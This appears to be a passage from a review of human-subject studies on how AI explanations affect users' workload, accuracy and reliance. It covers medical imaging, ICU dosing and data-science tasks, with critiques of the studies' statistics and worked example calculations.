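Herm describes the three terms as standardized, which often means that they are distances from the average. The published values fit much better if each term runs from 0 to 1. For the "why" explanation, performance is then 0.87, and an effort rating of 2 on the seven-point scale becomes (2 − 1) / 6 = 0.17. If an instant answer counts as a speed of 1 and an answer after 120 seconds as 0 (an assumption, since the paper doesn't give the end points), the speed is 1 − 34.5 / 120 = 0.71. The result is

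(0.87 × 0.71 − 0.17) / √2 ≈ 0.32

which is close to the published 0.34.

The model was about 96% accurate, but students without an explanation did no better than guessing, so they probably had no usable prediction from it either. The comparison may therefore show the benefit of getting help from an accurate AI rather than the benefit of explaining that help. The comparisons among the five types are more informative, but each rests on a single X-ray per student.

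### Tuning a virtual egg cooker

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations for Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings for a machine when nobody knows exactly how the settings affect the result. The program tries some settings, builds a rough model of the results and uses that model to choose what to try next.

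The 213 participants adjusted a virtual egg cooker with six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. They began with the program's imperfect recommendation and had five attempts to cook a soft-boiled egg, with feedback such as "slightly overcooked" after each one. They cooked three eggs without an explanation, then three with one. The explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text showing which settings to adjust and which to leave alone.

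Success rose from 29% to 54% of eggs. On scales from 0 to 100, mental demand fell from 65 to 59 and effort from 64 to 58 (both p < 0.001). The formats didn't differ significantly in success (p = 0.47) or in any measure of load.

Practice is again a problem, because the eggs without explanations always came first. By the fourth egg, participants had used the controls many times and may have found them less demanding even without explanations. The comparison between formats doesn't have this problem, because each group saw only one format. It can't prove that the formats were equally good, but it would probably have revealed any large difference.

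The result is compatible with Herm's. The three formats for the egg cooker gave nearly the same advice, while the five explanations of the X-rays answered different questions. Together, the two studies suggest that an explanation's content affects workload more than whether it is text or a chart.

The overall NASA-TLX score for the egg cooker didn't change significantly, even though mental demand, effort and frustration all fell. The likely reason is the item on which people rate their own performance. On the standard scale, a high score on this item means poor performance and adds to the load. Chakraborty and colleagues treat a high score as good, and it rose from 37 to 54. If they included it in the average without reversing it, the improvement counted as extra load and cancelled out most of the reductions elsewhere.

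### Why explanations add work in one study and save it in another

An explanation saves work when it replaces a search the user would otherwise have to make. Someone with six settings to adjust and only five attempts can waste them all on the wrong settings, and a line of advice rules out most of the possibilities. An explanation can also show a medical student where to look on an X-ray when they don't know. The breast specialists already knew how to examine an ultrasound image, so a map of the tumour with areas of high and low confidence gave them one more thing to compare with their own judgement.

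The clinicians spent more time on low-confidence images, and the loan participants found low-confidence applications harder. In both cases, the low figure probably made people check the advice by doing more of the thinking themselves. That extra work is useful if it catches mistakes, and removing the low figures to make the task easier would also remove a warning that the advice might be wrong.

Which display seems most demanding can also depend on how load is measured. In the ultrasound study, clinicians took longest with level 4 but reported the most stress with level 3, and their ratings of mental demand didn't differ significantly. With the housing charts, people took longer to read the full GAM but didn't rate it as significantly more effortful. The clinicians also rated ten images at once, so they had to average over easy and hard cases, whereas the loan participants rated each decision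 separately, which makes differences between cases easier to detect.

### Can explanations wear down a sense of control?

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a general theory of when explanations become harmful. They argue that explanations make people question their own reasoning, which uses working memory, the limited capacity to keep information in mind. In their theory, when working memory is overloaded, people lose their sense of control over the decision, which they call autonomy, and stop engaging with the AI.

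In the model, autonomy changes at a rate that depends on the amount of information, I:

rate = a − b × I − c × I²

average autonomy after time t = starting autonomy × e^(rate × t)

The number a is the natural rate of recovery, and b and c determine how quickly information reduces autonomy. Random fluctuations represent changes in attention. With invented values of 0.06 per minute for a and 0.01 for both b and c, the rate at one unit of information is 0.04, so autonomy grows. At two units the rate is zero. At three it is −0.06, and after ten minutes average autonomy has fallen to 55% of its starting level. People stop using the AI when their autonomy falls to a certain limit, which is lower for people with more working memory.

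Under this theory, designers should explain more when people feel in control and have spare capacity, and less when they are tired. Margondai and Mouloua describe how to test this, for example by asking people to rate their sense of control every 30 seconds and recording when they abandon the AI. So far they have checked the theory only with computer simulations, which can confirm that its predictions follow from its equations but not that people behave that way.

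The human evidence comes from earlier studies of other questions, and the paper doesn't always describe it accurately. It attributes accuracy figures of 55% for general explanations and 81% to 87% for explanations of single cases to a 2021 study of physicians by Wanner and colleagues, but these figures match Herm's results for medical students. It also cites the meal experiment for the claim that too much transparency overloads people, but that experiment tested ways to make people think before accepting advice, not steadily increasing amounts of explanation.

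Herm's results also fit poorly with the equation. In the equation, every extra bit of information lowers the rate, so people should keep the most control when they get no explanation. But the students reported the most effort without one. Effort isn't the same as control, and nobody measured their sense of control. Even so, if the harm works through cognitive load, the theory has to account for how a good explanation can reduce that load. For now, the theory is a hypothesis about long or demanding sessions, and none of the experiments above tested it.

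### Easy because the help was good, or because nobody checked

The loan experiment shows that low load can accompany bad decisions, although in the theory, the danger is high load. People found confident predictions about equally easy to deal with whether the predictions were right or wrong, and they mostly followed both. A bank therefore couldn't tell from the difficulty ratings alone which loans its staff had decided well.

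Mental efficiency doesn't solve this, even though it includes accuracy. Imagine a student who accepts a wrong suggestion immediately and without effort. Her performance and effort are both 0, so her score is 0. Another student spends a minute on the X-ray, rates the effort as 5 and gets it right. On the scale used above, her score is

(1 × 0.5 − 0.67) / √2 ≈ −0.12

The formula ranks the effortless mistake above the laborious correct answer. A hospital would rank them the other way round.

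Herm suspects that the simplest explanations encouraged overreliance, and recommends adding cognitive forcing. Lower effort generally went with better accuracy in his data, but the students who rated the effort as "extremely low" weren't the most accurate. He suggests that people may become careless when a task takes too little effort. His study didn't test whether students could spot a wrong recommendation, so we can't tell how many of the quick, correct answers came from checking the X-ray rather than trusting the model.

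Researchers can separate the two by including cases where they know the AI is wrong and comparing the workload on those cases with the rest. If people find both equally easy and follow the AI in both, they probably aren't checking. If cases with wrong advice take longer or feel harder, and people reject more of that advice, the explanation is helping them notice problems. Counterfactuals came closest to this second pattern in the loan experiment. Their effect on reported difficulty was 0.48 points more favourable when the AI was right than when it was wrong (p = 0.0009), and they seem to have helped people reject the wrong predictions.

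## Clinicians and data scientists: what expertise changes

Medical students benefited from explanations of chest X-rays, while breast specialists showed no clear benefit from extra detail, but the two experiments differed in more than the participants' expertise. A better test compares people with different expertise who do the same task with the same model.

### Estimating a pregnancy's age by eye

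Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate gestational age, the age of a pregnancy, from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Nine were sonographers and one was a doctor training in obstetrics. Their experience of fetal ultrasound ranged from under two years to more than ten. They judged 65 images without help, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The stages were at least a day apart.

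The model is an adaptation of ProtoPNet, a neural network that compares each new image with small patches of its training images. Each patch has a weight for each age band, and the model adds up:

score for an age band = sum of (similarity to a patch × that patch's weight for the band)

The model scores 13 bands between 13 and 42 weeks, most of them about two weeks wide, and the band with the highest score becomes the estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one patch and 0.5 to another. If the patches' weights are 2 and 1 for the band of 28 to 30 weeks, its score is 2.3. If they are 1 and 2 for the next band, its score is 1.9, so the estimate is 28 to 30 weeks.

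The explanation shows the patches that counted most, with heat maps and boxes marking the regions that match. The researchers summarized it for participants as "this looks like that". The model had 65 patches, too many to show, so they removed the small weights and retrained it. Four patches then covered 80% of the model's reasoning on average, compared with 42% before. A clinician can follow how the similarities add up, but they still come from a neural network she can't inspect.

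| Stage | Average error | Standard deviation between clinicians | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 4.3 days | 35% |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 6.6 days | 70% |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 4.2 days | 73% |

The estimate significantly reduced the error (p = 0.008), but the explanation didn't significantly reduce it further (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues analysed the stages as if different people had taken part in each. Comparing each clinician's own results between stages, using the individual changes published in the paper, gives a p-value of about 0.35. The 95% interval runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7 days, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit.

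The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it every time. They were experts in fetal ultrasound, but the task was unfamiliar. Sonographers normally measure structures such as the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and nobody trains them to estimate age by eye.

### Who gained from the explanation

With the explanation, six of the ten improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Some of these changes seem to reflect how closely people followed the model. The researchers describe five clinicians' agreement with the model individually, and the table shows those five.

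| Clinician | Agreement before and after the explanation | Change in error | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% → 98% | −7.1 days | Seeing where the model looked increased their trust |
| 1 | 29% → 37% | −7.1 days | They showed where to look, but were sometimes "completely off" |
| 4 | 100% → 100% | −1.1 days | They helped |
| 6 | 100% → 100% | +0.4 days | Proof of accuracy would be enough |
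| 8 | 97% → 69% | +4.4 days | They made the clinician lose interest in the model's predictions |

Clinician 0 may have improved simply by accepting more of an accurate model's estimates. Clinician 8 stopped revealing the predictions and so lost the help that had worked in the previous stage. Clinician 1's improvement is harder to explain this way, because it was as large as clinician 0's even though clinician 1 still mostly disagreed with the model.

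Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict which clinicians benefited from the explanations. But with only ten people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of experience. The more helpful clinicians later rated the explanations, the more their error tended to fall (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error, p = 0.014). A hospital couldn't use that rating to decide in advance who should see explanations, but it could ask people after a trial period.

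Several clinicians found the explanations confusing. One couldn't understand why some of them related to completely different ages from the one in the image. The design may have caused this, since Nicolson and colleagues had allowed each patch to count towards several age bands. This overlap makes sense in the calculation, but it looks like a mistake to someone who has been told that "this looks like that".

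The researchers also measured whether clinicians relied on the model when they should have, by comparing the model's error on each image with the clinician's own error on it in the first stage. If the true age is 170 days, the clinician guessed 150 and the model estimates 175, she should move her estimate towards the model's. By this measure, clinicians behaved appropriately on 66% of images without explanations and 69% with them (p = 0.3). The measure is generous, because moving from 150 to 151 would count as appropriate. In the last stage, underreliance was the more common mistake, as clinicians ignored a better model significantly more often than they followed a worse one.

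### Choosing doses in intensive care

Experience made little difference in a larger study either. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) recruited 86 intensive-care doctors, from juniors to consultants, for *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The doctors chose a dose of fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for each of 16 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first four patients were for practice.

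The doctors saw some patients' records without advice. For other patients, they also saw the doses other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses doctors chose for that patient with and without advice.

| Extra information | Average difference in fluid dose | Average difference in vasopressor dose |
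|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour (p = 0.872) | 0.04 mcg/kg per minute (p = 0.201) |
| AI's recommendation | 90 ml per hour (p = 0.002) | 0.05 mcg/kg per minute (p = 0.010) |
| AI's recommendation and explanation | 85 ml per hour (p = 0.007) | 0.05 mcg/kg per minute (p = 0.002) |

The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had almost no further effect. They took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, so the explanation didn't slow them down.

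The kind of explanation may be partly to blame. Nagendran and colleagues call it feature importance, but it isn't a feature attribution like SHAP. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. If a patient's heart rate exactly matched that average but their blood lactate was alarming, the list would include the heart rate but might omit the lactate, which a doctor would want to know about. The list explains why the patient belongs to the group, but not why the group should get that dose. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible.

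Years of experience had no detectable relationship with how closely doctors followed the AI's fluid dose (p = 0.862). More experienced doctors stayed slightly closer to the AI's vasopressor dose (r = −0.086, p = 0.047), but experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Unlike in the gestational-age study, finding the explanations useful didn't predict what people did with them. The two results are compatible because Nicolson and colleagues measured whether estimates became more accurate, while Nagendran and colleagues measured only whether doctors followed the advice. Nobody knows the ideal dose for each of these patients, so we can't tell whether the AI's influence helped them.

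### What doctors say they prefer

Even doctors at the same hospital can disagree about which explanations are good. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine about predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to stay in hospital. Each doctor judged ten real cases with three explanations for each:

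- a SHAP chart of how much each feature counted towards hospital or home
- a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, fitted to cases similar to the patient's
- a Bayesian network, which is a separate, interpretable model that links the features through probabilities

The doctors rated whether each explanation was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision, which the researchers call actionability. The two ratings generally rose together, except for the decision tree, where they were not significantly related among emergency doctors or among doctors with less than ten years' experience. Some of these doctors evidently understood the tree without finding it useful, or the reverse.

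Doctors preferred SHAP overall, and the Bayesian network came last. The infectious-disease doctors chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their answers, while the emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts that doctors in that specialty already use in their heads. The more experienced doctors were also almost evenly split between SHAP (48%) and the tree (44%). But two doctors rating the same cases didn't reach even moderate agreement about any of the methods, so a doctor's specialty and years of service don't reliably predict what that doctor will find clear.

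The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Agreement tended to increase with experience, particularly among the infectious-disease doctors.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger. The study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, but the hospital's decision may not have been the only reasonable one. Two doctors who thought aloud suggested that the wrong predictions were mostly borderline cases. Everyone also saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have built trust. The doctors didn't record a decision before they saw the AI's, so the study can't show how many changed their minds.

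### Novice and expert data scientists

All these clinicians were experts in medicine, but most knew little about machine learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studied the other kind of expertise by comparing 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. Each worked through a code notebook with a model that predicts which Titanic passengers survived. They thought aloud while exploring the data and a set of SHAP charts, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

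Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly, and experts answered 74.2%. The researchers attribute this to different styles of work more than to ability. Novices went through the charts one by one, asked what the colours and axes meant, and returned to the charts to confirm their answers. Experts began with hypotheses about the data, studied one chart of each kind, skimmed the similar ones, and used SHAP mainly to check what they already believed. Many experts eventually felt they understood enough and stopped looking at the charts.

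The time each group spent only partly supports this account. Novices spent 12.1% of the session on the SHAP tutorial and experts 8.7%, but both groups spent about 32% on the charts. If experts skimmed, they must have spent the saved time on something else, such as the denser charts they preferred. Researchers could test this account by randomly assigning some experts to read every chart and checking whether their scores rise.

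The difference in scores may be due to chance. It is two thirds of a question, and the standard deviation within each group was about 17 percentage points. A t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from an 8-point advantage for experts to a 21-point advantage for novices. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group to detect a true difference of this size reliably.

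The experts and novices also didn't differ much. All the participants were between 21 and 30, and most had a graduate degree. Naqvi and colleagues sorted them mainly by scores on a test of AI literacy, and chose the cut-off partly to get groups of similar size. On a seven-point scale, experts rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5.4 and novices at 4.5. Comparing beginners with people who have run models in production for 15 years might give different results. The ten questions also mostly test whether someone can read a model's output, not whether they can build a sound model or spot a bad one.

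What people said and did in the sessions is more informative. Many novices treated SHAP as the truth about the data. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and so judged that a prediction made sense. In fact women were more likely to survive, as another novice read from a chart. Someone who had looked at the raw data first would probably have caught the mistake.

Experts were more suspicious, but not always for good reasons. Several blamed SHAP for problems in the data or the model, and saw these as a reason to ignore the charts. Only two recognized that SHAP had revealed the problems. Others distrusted SHAP because they couldn't see how it calculated its values. One didn't know whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. A SHAP value is an input's whole contribution, not a rate per unit. A sentence in the tutorial might have answered this question, which novices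 were less likely to ask.

Naqvi and colleagues suggest that teams could benefit from having both experts and novices. Each person would write down an interpretation before the group discusses it, so that experts don't talk novices out of something they have noticed. This seems sensible, but the study did not test it, because everyone worked alone.

### Do novices need less explanation or more?

The data scientists' preferences support the common advice to give novices simple explanations and experts detailed ones. Novices liked plain bar charts and called complex charts "cluttered" and "noisy". Experts found the bar charts too simple and wanted dense charts from which they could draw their own conclusions. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends adapting explanations to users' expertise as they read, and layering the detail so that they see the essentials first.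 One of the experts it quotes called existing explanations overwhelming even for people with experience.

However, the novices who disliked the complex charts still read them more accurately by the end of a session of little more than an hour. They wouldn't have had the chance to learn if they had seen only bar charts.

In other workplaces, experts ask for shorter explanations than novices do, which is the opposite of the common advice. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that expert workers wanted brief signals that could quickly support or challenge their judgement, while less experienced workers wanted fuller reasons so they could learn how to think through a case. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. They suggest that juniors may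 need detailed explanations while they develop their clinical reasoning, and that seniors mainly need an explanation when the AI disagrees with them.

This evidence is also thin. Only two of Rahman and colleagues' 14 interviewees said that the need for explanations depends on experience, and only three were juniors. One of the quoted statements is a senior nurse's view of what junior staff need. Juniors might agree with her, but their own accounts would be better evidence.

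Some studies of performance suggest the same. Nicolson et al. and Nagendran et al. both cite a chest X-ray experiment in which explanations improved the accuracy of doctors who weren't specialists in the task, but not of specialists. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies et al., 2023), 23 health professionals used a tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Those with less expertise found it more helpful (r = −0.482, p = 0.02), but they said so before seeing any explanation, so this shows who wanted advice, not explanations. Adding a SHAP chart and a plot of earlier patients didn't significantly change the group's trust, satisfaction or understanding.

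Novices' greater need for help also leaves them more exposed when the help is wrong. Wysocki and colleagues included two patients whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home, because it considered only COVID-19 and not the complications of cancer treatment. With the score alone, 65% of participants followed the wrong advice for one patient, and with the explanation, 48% followed it for the other. Because the patients differed, we can't attribute the lower rate to the explanation. The chart could list only the features the tool used, so participants had to know about the missing complications already.

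Much of the disagreement about novices disappears once we specify the subject in which they are novices. The data scientists who wanted more detail were experts in machine learning and wanted to check the method, while the senior clinicians who wanted less were experts in medicine and could check the conclusion against the patient. A consultant who has never seen a SHAP chart probably doesn't need a paragraph on why low oxygen is dangerous, but she may need a sentence on what the bars mean. The ward managers who misread the prediction intervals were in the same position. A junior doctor with a degree in statistics would need the medical explanation rather than help reading the chart.

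To serve both clinicians and data scientists, a designer would need at least two settings from "simple" to "detailed", one for explaining the subject and one for explaining the model.

### Who counts as an expert?

Published studies often don't report enough to separate these kinds of expertise. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, distinguish knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI. They found that most studies report only some of these, and that most rely on participants' ratings of their own knowledge. They recommend reporting more objective information, such as education, role, certificates and years of experience.

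By their count, only 12 of 41 papers tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for. Their table seems to list some papers twice, leaving 37 different papers, 11 of which included domain experts, but the share is about 30% either way. Most of the other papers tested their systems with crowd workers or data analysts.

Differences in participants' expertise and in how realistic the tasks were could explain some contradictory results on automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice uncritically. In Ziadeh and Knoche's survey, all four studies that found no automation bias had domain experts doing realistic tasks. Most of those that found it used crowd workers or unrealistic tasks, and the other three found only weak evidence of it. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that crowd workers have little reason to check the advice. But experts doing realistic tasks can still show the bias,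 as did the doctors who accepted most of the wrong COVID-19 predictions.

Naqvi and colleagues' recruitment shows how hard it is to measure expertise. They first advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn and got 400 responses with high scores on the AI literacy test. Interviews showed that most of these people knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI to get through the study. The researchers discarded this group and recruited again through university newsletters, professional channels and personal contacts. They had also tried a self-rated AI literacy questionnaire, but almost everyone rated themselves highly, so it couldn't separate experts from novices.

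Years of experience are harder to fake, but they don't always reflect skill at the task in question. A sonographer with ten years' experience has spent almost none of that time estimating ages by eye. A short practice test on that task, with and without the explanation, would better show what help she needs.

### Learning which help to give

Instead of sorting people into novices and experts, a system could learn from their results what works for whom. Buçinca and colleagues had suggested after their cognitive forcing experiment that different people may need different kinds of help. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a way to choose among them. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to the best results over time. The designer has to define three things:

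- The state is what the program knows before each decision. Here it includes how uncertain the AI is and the person's Need for Cognition.
- The action is what the program does next. Here it picks one of four types of assistance.
- The reward is the result that it tries to increase. The researchers had two objectives, making accurate decisions and learning about the task.

The program learns "offline", from stored records rather than by experimenting on new users. To collect those records, the researchers had people make decisions while a program picked the type of assistance at random, with each type equally likely. They then used the records to calculate policies, which are rules for choosing the assistance in each state.

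A standard way to compare actions is to add the immediate reward to the reward that should follow:

value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the situation it leads to

The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. In an invented example that looks just one step ahead, a person who sees the AI's answer gets 80% of current cases right but learns little, and gets 50% of later cases right alone. If she sees only a hint, she gets 70% right both now and later. With γ at 0.9, the answer is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25 and the hint 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.33, so the program gives the hint. With γ at 0.2, the values are 0.90 and 0.84, so it gives the answer. A hospital that trains junior doctors might choose 0.9, and a busy emergency ward might choose 0.2.

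The researchers conclude that the method is promising for choosing assistance and for discovering how people decide with AI. They also report evidence that designers should consider Need for Cognition. In the loan experiment, however, that trait made no detectable difference to accuracy, so a policy that depends on it for one task may not work for another.

Limited data is a practical obstacle. With four types of assistance, two levels of AI uncertainty and two levels of Need for Cognition, 1,000 recorded decisions would be split across 16 combinations, or about 62 for each. Adding three levels of expertise would make 48 combinations, with about 21 decisions for each. A statistical model can share information between similar combinations, but ten sonographers wouldn't provide enough decisions to learn a separate policy for each of them.

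### Timing help to the person's workload

A system can also respond to a person's current state. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes one that detects mental overload during demanding online tasks and then offers help from a language model. It measures mouse movements and how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating. Because people differ in both, it sets thresholds for each person and keeps updating them.

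The researchers compared giving people help when they seemed overloaded with giving it at deliberately wrong moments and at random ones. Accuracy was 41% at baseline, 62% with well-timed help, and 51% and 55% in the other two conditions. Getting help at all therefore accounts for 10 to 14 percentage points of the improvement, and the timing for another 7 to 11. People reported less mental effort when help was well timed, and badly timed help caused stress and frustration.

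This is fairly direct evidence that the timing of help matters, but not that the sensors detected overload specifically. Stress and difficult questions can also make people sweat or move the mouse differently. If the system was actually picking out the hardest questions, it could have achieved much of the same benefit by measuring question difficulty instead of monitoring the person. The system also adjusted only the timing of help, not its level of detail.

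Conversations offer a cheaper signal of difficulty than skin sensors. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), an observational study of conversations with AI, suggests treating repeated requests for clarification as a sign that the current style of answer isn't working. It warns against simply telling an AI to be concise, because short answers may leave out what a person needs to understand an unfamiliar subject. The researchers present these ideas as hypotheses to test in experiments, since they only observed people and didn't change the answers.

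### Adapting to experience, or finding a format for everyone

Some evidence also supports adapting AI advice and explanations to the user's expertise. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching the assertiveness of an AI's advice to the clinician's experience reduced errors and diagnosis time. Naqvi and colleagues cite a study in which tailoring the details of explanations to expertise improved results.

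People with different levels of expertise also find their own ways to use the same tool. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes AICare, a system that clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics used to analyse complex cases. Junior clinicians used it to structure and speed up their analysis, while senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticizing the system. Overall, clinicians still reported a lower workload with AICare than without it (p = 0.023). The seniors' extra time may help catch mistakes, so judging the tool by speed alone could be misleading.

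Letting users choose what they see also carries a risk. If the detail is in layers, a novice who trusts the first chart has no reason to open the second, even if the second shows why the first is misleading. The clinician who chose to stop revealing the model's predictions ended up with a larger error. People can choose well only if they can find out which help improves their decisions, for example through feedback on past cases.

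To show that adapting explanations to users' expertise works, researchers would have to randomly assign both novices and experts to simple or detailed explanations. Adaptation is worthwhile only if the better format differs between the two groups, and detecting that difference usually takes many more participants than detecting an overall benefit. With ten or twenty professionals, researchers will mostly find that individuals differ without being able to say why.

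Nicolson and colleagues argue that personalization may be the wrong response to such differences, though they don't rule it out. Their clinicians may have reacted so differently because the explanation suited hardly anyone's way of working. None of them had analysed images with heat maps before, and they were used to measurements and anatomical landmarks. The researchers suggest looking for a format that produces more uniform results, for example by linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines or training people to use them. For sonographers, that might mean a model that points to the structures they already measure.
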